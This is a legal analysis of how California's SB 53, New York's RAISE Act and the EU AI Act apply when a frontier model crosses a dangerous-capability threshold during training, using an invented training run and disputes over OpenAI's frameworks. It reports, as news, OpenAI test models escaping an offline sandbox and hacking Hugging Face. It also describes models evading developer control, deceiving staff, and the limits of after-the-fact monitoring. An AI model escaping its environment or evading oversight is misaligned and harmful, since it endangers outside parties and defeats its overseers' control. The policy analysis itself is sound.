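# Legal duties when an AI model crosses a capability threshold during development

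## The three regimes and the stages at which a model is built

Developers of the largest AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Testing often begins during training, well before customers can use the model. Three bodies of law affect what a developer must do when a test shows that a model has such an ability: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act; and the European Union's AI Act, together with a voluntary Code of Practice.

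### Stages of development

A model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of what comes next. This can take months on tens of thousands of chips. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that staff can question, test, train further or put to work.

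Post-training comes next. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards success. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent, and it is usually when developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Internal use often starts before post-training ends, with staff using a checkpoint to write code or run experiments. Release comes last, through an app, a paid interface for other companies' software, or publication of the weights. These stages can repeat or overlap. Developers return to released models and train them again, and staff may be working with one checkpoint while the developer is already training its successor.

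A model can have a dangerous ability before release because the ability is in its weights, and release only changes who can reach the model. A network that learns to predict scientific text picks up some virology from that text without anyone programming it in, and the developer finds out how much by testing. Early tests can mislead in both directions. A raw checkpoint has not been trained to refuse, so it may give help that the finished product would withhold. It also follows instructions badly, so a test may understate what nearly the same weights will do after post-training or with better tools. A developer that tests every few weeks learns that a model has crossed a threshold at the next test, which may be some time after it happened.

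A model can also harm outsiders before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit invokes public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These are allegations, but they concern conduct that took place entirely before any release.

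### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The word "threshold" has two senses in this field. One is a compute threshold, an amount of arithmetic, counted in operations (often abbreviated FLOP), above which a law applies to a model whatever the model can do. SB 53 and RAISE set theirs at 10^26 operations. The AI Act's figure for its strictest class of general-purpose models is 10^25, a tenth of that. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

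A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, at which a rule or a promise calls for some action. Someone has to test a model and judge what the results mean to decide whether it has reached the threshold, because this can't be calculated. Two competent teams may disagree about the answer.

Compute is a rough stand-in for danger, and a model below the compute threshold can still be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider, among other things, how well developers can tell before training starts whether the law will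 cover them.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

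Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report certain safety incidents. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state.

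"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, from a source other than this type of AI model, does not count.

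Reports under SB 53 go to the California Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

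### New York's RAISE Act

New York has enacted two versions of RAISE. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a "chapter amendment" with lawmakers, a follow-up statute that rewrites a law the governor has just approved. She signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that largely uses the wording of California's law, so accounts of RAISE from 2025 describe the repealed text.

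The current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million as SB 53. RAISE explicitly covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York, so a company based elsewhere can still be covered. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contains a filing rule that SB 53 lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons. The listed contents include nothing about the model's capabilities, so the filing is closer to a business registration than to a safety licence.

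DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, receives the filings and can write further rules. The Attorney General can sue for penalties. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 its duties do not yet bind anyone. To prepare, the state opened the registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

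### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and additional duties on those whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. It has no revenue test and covers providers based outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists the four additional duties in Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office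 since August 2, 2026.

Article 55 is short, and its phrase "assess and mitigate" is vague. The Code, published on July 10, 2025, gives more detail. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, sets out a process for managing risk under Article 55. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can cite its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act.

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Commission can still find that the provider has broken it. Article 55 allows providers to rely on the Code until there are harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but the Act uses that phrase only for harmonised standards.

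The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means explaining how its own methods meet each duty. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps.

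### Release and internal use in legal terms

The laws define what is ordinarily called "release" in two ways. SB 53 and RAISE, in identical wording, define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...". Making it available mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A developer that gives an outside laboratory a checkpoint for safety testing has therefore not deployed it. Early access for a customer's own business does count as deployment, even if the public doesn't know about it.

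The AI Act's term is "placing on the market", which means first making a model available on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Unlike "deploy", the term depends on where the model is supplied, so a launch confined to the United States is a deployment under the state laws but does not place the model on the EU market.

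Both state statutes rely on the phrase "internal use", but neither defines it. Its natural meaning is use of a model by its own developer, before or after release. Neither statute defines "third party" either, so it is unclear whether use by a contractor or a sister company would count as internal. The AI Act also leaves internal use undefined. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own product and puts that product on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

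### An example run

An invented example helps show where each duty starts. A developer trains a model on 100,000 chips. Each chip averages 4×10^14 operations a second after accounting for time lost to waiting and communication. Together they perform 4×10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5×10^24 a day. At that rate, the planned 3×10^26 operations take about 87 days.

| Day | Operations so far | Event |
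|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Training begins |
| 20 | about 6.9×10^25 | An automated test of a checkpoint puts it past the developer's own threshold for biological weapons |
| 45 | about 1.6×10^26 | A fuller test confirms the result |
| 87 | 3×10^26 | Planned end of the run |

Staff already use a checkpoint for coding. No outsider has access to the model, and no one has been harmed. The developer has revenue above $500 million, does part of the work in New York, and has signed the Code. It plans to release the model in the United States and the EU. The run passes 10^26 operations on about day 29, between the two tests, which matters under the state laws because of how they count compute.

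Suppose the result of day 20 reaches the company's lawyers that afternoon. They have four questions to answer about what the law requires. The first is whether the developer must assess the model further by running the fuller test, and by when. The second is whether it must tell an authority or the public, and whether an unconfirmed result is enough to trigger that duty. The third is whether it must act, for instance by guarding the weights more closely or restricting which staff can use the checkpoint. The fourth is whether it must stop, which could mean halting the training run, ending the coding work or cancelling the release. The developer could do any one of these without the other two.

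## When a model still in training comes under the law

Before the lawyers can answer any of those four questions, they have to work out whether the law covers the model on day 20. In all three regimes, this depends mainly on how much compute the developer has used or plans to use, and almost not at all on the weapons test.

### The gap in the state definitions

Under SB 53 and RAISE, planned compute counts towards whether someone is a frontier developer, but the definition of a frontier model mentions only compute already used. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. New York copied both definitions in RAISE.

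By day 20 the example run has used about 6.9×10^25 operations, or 69% of the threshold. The developer plans to use three times the threshold. The checkpoint is a frontier model on that day only if the planned operations count.

Suppose that only completed operations count. Then the checkpoint is not a frontier model on day 20, whatever it can do with biology. This matters because the main duties in both statutes concern frontier models. The framework has to apply to the developer's "frontier models", and every kind of reportable incident involves one. A company that has trained such a model before is already a large frontier developer and already has a framework, but neither statute would oblige it to apply that framework to the new checkpoint until about day 29. (The gap may matter less if the framework's own wording covers early checkpoints, since both states penalise a large developer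 that fails to comply with its own framework.)

The wording supports this reading. "Was trained" is in the past tense, and the drafters wrote "intends to use" in the definition just before it, so they knew how to include planned compute when they wanted to. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also support it. They define catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size, and the legislature could have used that wider term throughout the act but did not. Under those provisions, an employee of a frontier developer who is responsible for safety risks can therefore be protected when warning about the day-20 checkpoint, even if it is not yet a frontier model.

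If planned operations also count, the model is a frontier model from day 0, and the day-20 result falls under the statute. The main argument for this reading is that the definition of a developer doesn't work otherwise. Nobody can have "initiated the training of" a frontier model if a model only becomes one after 10^26 operations. "Intends to use" would also add nobody whom "has used" doesn't cover, and courts generally avoid readings that leave words with no effect. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings state that safety will depend partly on due care in the "development" of frontier models. RAISE has no liberal-construction clause, but it forbids large developers to "develop" a frontier model without first filing a document with the state, which would be odd if a model could become a frontier model only partway through its development.

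A court could also count planned compute when deciding who is a developer and completed compute when deciding what is a frontier model. This would give effect to every word, but "frontier model" would have one meaning inside the definition of a developer and another everywhere else. The argument that every word must have effect is strong on who is a developer but weaker on when duties attach to a particular model. An attorney general who sought penalties for something a company did on day 20 would face a serious textual defence.

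By day 45 the problem is nearly resolved, because the run has used about 1.6×10^26 operations and the checkpoint is over the threshold even without counting the training still planned. The checkpoint is a working model in its own right, and it has already been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer might still argue that "was trained" means that training has finished, which will not happen before day 87, but that reading would let a company put off the duties indefinitely by continuing to train.

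The larger the training run, the smaller the share of it that falls in the gap. In the example, the gap takes up a third of the training. It would take up the first tenth of a run of 10^27 operations, but the first five-sixths of one planned at 1.2×10^26, just over the threshold.

The gap can also become permanent. Suppose the developer cancels the run because of the day-20 result and keeps the checkpoint for research. The developer has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to. If only completed operations count, the checkpoint never becomes a frontier model, and even if planned operations count, it arguably stops being one when the plan changes. The developer would then hold a model that is past the company's own threshold for biological weapons but that neither statute clearly covers.

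### What counts towards the total

Both states also count the operations used to train any "preceding foundation model", so a company can't reset the total by starting from an older model. If the developer in the example had started from a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, it would have passed 10^26 between day 14 and day 15, before the early test.

Neither statute contains a method of counting or a margin of error. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain both, for the purposes of the AI Act. A provider can estimate compute from its hardware with the formula

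C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak in actual use. The example's 4×10^14 operations a second would fit a chip with a peak of about 10^15 running at 40%. Alternatively, for a common type of language model, the provider can multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and multiply the result by six.

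In the European Commission's view, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. They need not count safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, or the training of a separate reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a provider trains one model to imitate another. A distilled model can therefore gain considerable ability from a parent whose training compute is not counted in its total.

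The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. That margin has no legal force in California or New York, but even with an error of that size, the run in the example would pass 10^26 after the early test and before the fuller one. It would do so around day 22 if the chips ran 30% faster than the developer believed, and around day 41 if they ran 30% slower.

### New York's disclosure statement

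The filing rule in RAISE applies to development itself, so it can bind a company before training starts. If planned operations count, the example developer needs a statement on file before day 0 for any part of the work it does in New York. If only completed operations count, it has until about day 29. The daily penalties for the disputed period are small. The text published by the New York State Legislature sets them at $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $29,000 in total, and the state office can impose them only after notice and a hearing. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document, and that power may also cover the statement. The daily penalty provision also has a drafting flaw, because it applies to anyone who develops "a large frontier model", a term the statute does not define.

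The statute has no exemption for training runs already under way when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company partway through training on that date will need a current statement to continue any of the work in New York. It must also pay its share of the office's operating costs, which the state divides among the large developers.

A statement lasts two years. The developer has to renew it earlier if ownership of the model changes or if the information in the statement materially changes. None of that information concerns capabilities, so crossing a capability threshold on day 20 does not require the developer to file again.

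The office could change this. It decides the form of the statement and can require more information than the statute lists. It can also adopt additional reporting requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. The statute's examples are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is not exhaustive, so the office could arguably adopt a rule on test results during training.

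### The AI Act's presumption and the two-week notice

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

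Capability in this sense is judged against the best models in the field, and the European Commission expects the required level to rise as those models improve. This differs from a capability threshold, and skill at designing a pathogen would not on its own put a model in the class. In the example, the run passes 10^25 operations on about day 3, when it is roughly 3% complete. The checkpoint saved that day may be far behind every leading model, but the presumption still applies because it is based on total compute.

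Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the compute threshold or after it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier. Usually, the two weeks will start when it becomes known that the model will meet the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act explains that companies plan large runs and allocate the chips in advance, so they can know this before training is complete. The Commission's guidelines also tell providers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should monitor actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists, in case the total rises.

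The example developer plans a run 30 times the size of the EU threshold, so a 30% error in its estimate wouldn't change whether the run crosses it. If the developer settles the plan 30 days before training, the notice is due two weeks later, 16 days before training. Even if it ignored the plan and waited until the model passed 10^25 FLOP on day 3, it would have to notify by day 17, before the first weapons test.

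The Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, here 3.0×10^26, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The notice therefore contains nothing about what the model can do. The duty to notify does not arise again on day 20 or day 45, because no capability test currently triggers it. The Commission could add benchmarks and other indicators to Article 51 by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Without such an act, the only triggers under its guidelines are based on compute.

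Under Article 52, a provider that objects to the classification can argue, along with its notice, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and expects it to include the benchmark results it has or can forecast. A provider that accepts the classification doesn't need to send any results with its notice. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether planned or already in place, as a valid ground, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The provider remains bound by its duties while the Commission considers the argument.

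Under the Code, a signatory must also confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework is the document in which the signatory describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The signatory then has five business days to give the framework to the AI Office. The table applies these periods to the example, assuming the developer uses all the time available at each step.

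| Step | Plan settled 30 days before training | Provider waits until the model passes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The two weeks begin | Day −30 | Day 3 |
| Notice due | Day −16 | Day 17 |
| Framework confirmed | Day 12 | Day 45 |
| Framework with the AI Office | About day 19 | About day 52 |

The first column covers a developer that follows the Commission's guidelines. By the day-20 test, the AI Office would have a compute estimate and a general account of how the company deals with dangerous results, but under the timetable it would not receive the test result itself.

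### Whether EU duties apply before release

Article 52 deals only with the notice. The substantive duties are in Article 55, and lawyers disagree about whether they bind a developer whose model is not yet on the EU market.

The case that they do starts with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Because development is listed separately, the drafters seem to have had in mind risks that arise before release. Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures along "the entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 takes the same approach to cybersecurity. The recitals don't define when a lifecycle begins, but the European Commission considers that it begins at the start of the large pre-training run and covers everything the provider later does to the model. The Commission also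 considers that a provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model meets the test in Article 51. If this is right, the example developer has owed the Article 55 duties since about day 3.

The opposing argument is that on day 20 the company is not yet a provider and its training run is an excluded activity. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. For AI systems, the applications that companies build around models, the same provision also covers "putting into service", which can include a company's own use, but it does not extend that phrase to models. The Act's definition of a model provider covers only someone who places the model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(8) also excludes "any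 research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market or enter service. Recital 97 indicates that the obligations for models should apply once they are on the market.

Article 52 is a problem for the opposing case. It requires notice when it becomes known that a model will pass the threshold, which fits a model still in training, and such a model is usually not yet on the market. The duty could instead cover a company that continues to train a model already on the market and takes it past 10^25. But recital 112 refers to knowledge that comes from planning a run and allocating chips in advance, which fits an original training run better. The European Commission has also acted on the wider view. It expected any company that was training such a model on August 2, 2025, or planning to, with the intention of putting it on the market, to notify within two weeks of that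 date.

The word "development" in Article 55 does not settle whether any duties begin before release. A provider continues to develop a model after putting it on sale, so the word would still have meaning if every duty began at release. The recitals don't settle the question either, because recital 97 supports one reading and recital 114 the other. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles but does not let them override those articles.

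The Act could be read to bind the provider from release, but to require it then to show that it had dealt with systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, including training. This reading may give effect to most of these provisions. A company can't go back on release day and assess a checkpoint it ignored months earlier, so the example developer would have to act on the day-20 result if it wanted to launch lawfully in Europe. The Commission, however, might have no breach to pursue before the launch.

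The Commission's position appears to be stricter than this. Its guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A company that relied on Article 2(8) during training would be counting on the Court to reject the Commission's reading. The argument is harder for signatories to make, because the Code expressly covers development before a model is on the market. The example developer has signed, so it has already undertaken to manage systemic risk during the training run.

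### Models that never leave the company

The legal position changes if the day-45 result persuades the example developer to cancel the launch and keep the model for its own staff. No release will then trigger duties covering what happened before it, so the Act applies only if internal use can itself bring a model under it.

Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists examples of models it treats as placed on the market, including a model that a company uses for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An engineer's use of the checkpoint to write throwaway test scripts would seem to be exempt, but a company's use of it to screen job applicants in Dublin would not be. Coding work for the company's commercial products is harder to classify, because the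 guidelines do not explain how much a product must depend on a process before the process is essential.

Pistillo (2025) makes a broader argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an unreviewed preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He reasons that companies rarely use a model on its own, because it can do little useful work until they build it into a system with tools, permissions and access to their computers. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. It follows that a company which gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Europe has legally placed the underlying model on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) would then end at the first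 internal deployment, whether or not the model was ever released to the public.

The argument is consistent with the difference in wording between models and systems, since it brings the model under the Act through the system. Pistillo supports it by pointing out that otherwise the Act could, strangely, apply to a company's weak internal systems but not to those built on its most capable models. The main difficulty is that the same recital contains an exemption for purely internal processes. He quotes the exemption in a footnote but does not explain how his conclusion fits with it. If every internal system put into service brought its model under the Act, the exemption would cover very little. The Commission's narrower test gives effect to both parts of the recital, so it is probably the better guide.

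A developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems whose "sole purpose", in both development and use, is scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly. He compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On that comparison, a small model that researchers train to study deception would qualify. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, partly because much scientific research is done on a very large scale. Even a broad reading would not help the example developer, which trained a general-purpose model to sell and whose staff use it for ordinary coding.

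Pistillo's main argument also doesn't apply if all the staff who use the model work in the United States, because the company has then not supplied the system for its own use "in the Union". He suggests that Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, might still apply if the company shared the model's research results with a European office. But that provision mentions only systems, so reaching the Article 55 duties on models would require a further step. A developer could therefore have a model past its own weapons threshold and owe no Article 55 duties if it cancelled the launch, kept the model among its American staff and gave it no essential part in any service. SB 53 would still apply, as would RAISE once in force, because both expressly cover internal use and the training run has passed 10^26 operations by day 45.

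## Who sets the capability threshold and what makes it binding

All three regimes require the developer to write its own thresholds, and none sets a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must act during training. The example developer's duties after the day-45 result therefore depend heavily on a document it wrote itself, probably before the run began.

### Thresholds under the state laws

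SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, listed in section 22757.12(a). The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (paragraph 2), how it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments (paragraph 3), and how it reviews the results and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house (paragraph 4). It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight (paragraph 10).

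The California Legislature left the rest to the companies. A developer chooses its mitigations and whether to have one threshold or several, and no official has to approve its framework. The thresholds don't have to be numerical. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

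RAISE has almost the same list of topics, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of them. This could matter for a vague framework. A sentence promising that the company "tests for dangerous capabilities and responds appropriately" might barely pass as a description of an approach, but it would be hard to defend as a detailed account of how the company handles a topic.

Because developers choose their own thresholds, the same test result can place a heavier legal duty on the more cautious of two companies. Suppose the day-45 test shows that the checkpoint can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. A company that set its threshold at that level must now do whatever its framework promises, while a company that set its threshold at designing and producing a new pathogen without human help has not yet reached it.

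The law may limit how high a company can set its threshold. Paragraph 2 concerns thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the statutory definition of that risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. If a company set its threshold so high that a model giving such help did not cross it, the Attorney General could argue that the company had failed to publish a "compliant document", a failure that both states penalise. The company would answer that it must describe its thresholds but need not choose good ones. The wording of SB 53 favours the company, since its main verb is "describes".

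### Tiers under the EU Code

The EU Code also lets the developer choose the level, but it sets more conditions. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define capability thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers", for each of the main risks the Code lists, including biological weapons and offensive hacking. The signatory must define the tiers by what a model can do, but may add other measures, such as how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

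Under Measure 1.1, the framework must outline the mitigations the signatory would need at each tier. It must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the signatory must explain its assumptions.

In the example, if the biological weapons tier was the highest the developer had defined, the model has reached every tier by day 45. Because one tier must remain unreached, the developer must define a higher one and decide what safeguards it would require.

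On the timetable in the previous section, the AI Office receives the framework on about day 19. If the company had forecast that none of its models would reach the tier for two years, the next day's test would cast doubt on that forecast, and the day-45 test would refute it. The Code requires signatories to keep this information up to date. Neither state law requires such a forecast.

### How a promise becomes a duty

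Both state legislatures noted in their findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Ordinarily, a company that departs from a safety policy on its website breaks no law unless it has misled someone or bound itself by contract. SB 53 and RAISE change this by requiring a large frontier developer to publish a framework and "comply with" it, and by penalising one that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

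The company decides what commitments to put in its framework, but it must then keep them. To win a penalty on this ground, an attorney general would have to show that the framework contained a commitment, that the commitment applied to the model at the time, and that the company did not keep it. The state would not need to prove that anyone was harmed or that the commitment was sensible.

The duty covers only a company's frontier AI framework, not its other safety statements. A company could publish a short framework to comply and keep its more ambitious promises in a separate policy. An attorney general might argue that the separate policy is legally part of the framework, because the statutes broadly define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. This dispute could determine whether a well-known promise is enforceable.

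In the EU, a signatory of the Code commits to implementing its own framework, but that commitment is less directly tied to the law. A company that breaks its framework can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it complies with Article 55. Article 55 itself applies however little the company commits to in its framework. The state laws contain no comparable general duty to mitigate catastrophic risk.

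### Three clauses on day 45

Three invented clauses show how much depends on the wording of a developer's framework. Suppose the example developer's framework includes only one of them to govern its response when a model passes the biological weapons threshold. By day 45, the state definitions clearly cover the checkpoint, and the fuller test has confirmed the result.

**"We will pause training"** requires the developer to pause, because the condition is met and "will" is mandatory. If the developer trains on to day 87 as planned, it has failed to comply with its framework, even if nothing goes wrong and it never releases the model. The clause sets no length for the pause and no condition for ending it, so the company might claim that a weekend was enough. It covers only training, so staff can go on using the checkpoint for coding. It is also unclear whether the company should have paused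 on day 20, since "passes the threshold" could refer to the automated test or only to a confirmed result.

**"We will review the model's risks before deployment."** If "deployment" has its statutory meaning, nothing is due on day 45, because no outsider is about to get the model. The developer can finish the run and hold the review just before launch. But the statutory definition doesn't settle what the company meant by the word in its own document, and a court would have to work that out. Many engineers call giving a model to a company's own staff "internal deployment". On that reading the review is already late, since staff are using the checkpoint. Under either reading the clause requires only a review, so a company that held one, concluded that the risk was severe and went ahead would have kept this promise.

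The wording "We may consider further safeguards" creates no duty to act, because a company can't break a promise that leaves it free to do nothing. Such a clause may not belong in a lawful framework, because it doesn't describe how the company applies mitigations. SB 53 requires that description, and RAISE requires it in detail. The clause would also fall short of the Code, which calls for signatories to state the mitigations they would need to have in place at each tier.

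A company's lawyers would prefer "may consider" to "will pause", because only "will pause" exposes the company to penalties on day 45. The duty to comply therefore gives developers a reason to write weaker promises.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with a framework under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's testing and safeguards, put the model at the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. It was the first model OpenAI had launched at that level. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

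*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to follow its framework and may therefore have broken the law. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment at the High level. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that the model's High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards.

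OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards for every internal deployment at the High level. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

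Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. If a court did, it would have little guidance on how to interpret it. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would count against OpenAI, but a framework is not a contract. Judges are also wary of penalizing someone for breaking an unclear rule.

Even if OpenAI's interpretation were accepted, its position would still depend on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation for this and had relied on proxy tests, supported by its own experts' judgement. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't establish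 how well the model would work without any human direction, but it weakens the claim that its autonomy is limited.

If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. The system card describes asynchronous monitoring of internal use, which checked activity afterwards and could not block it. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. The case for a breach is therefore serious, but it depends on rejecting either OpenAI's reading of its framework or its assessment of the model.

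The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation remains unproven. In the autumn, the office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

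### OpenAI's promise to halt at "Critical"

A similar argument broke out after the Hugging Face attack in July, this time over a promise close to "we will pause training". *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" if a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above High in its framework. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels across many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

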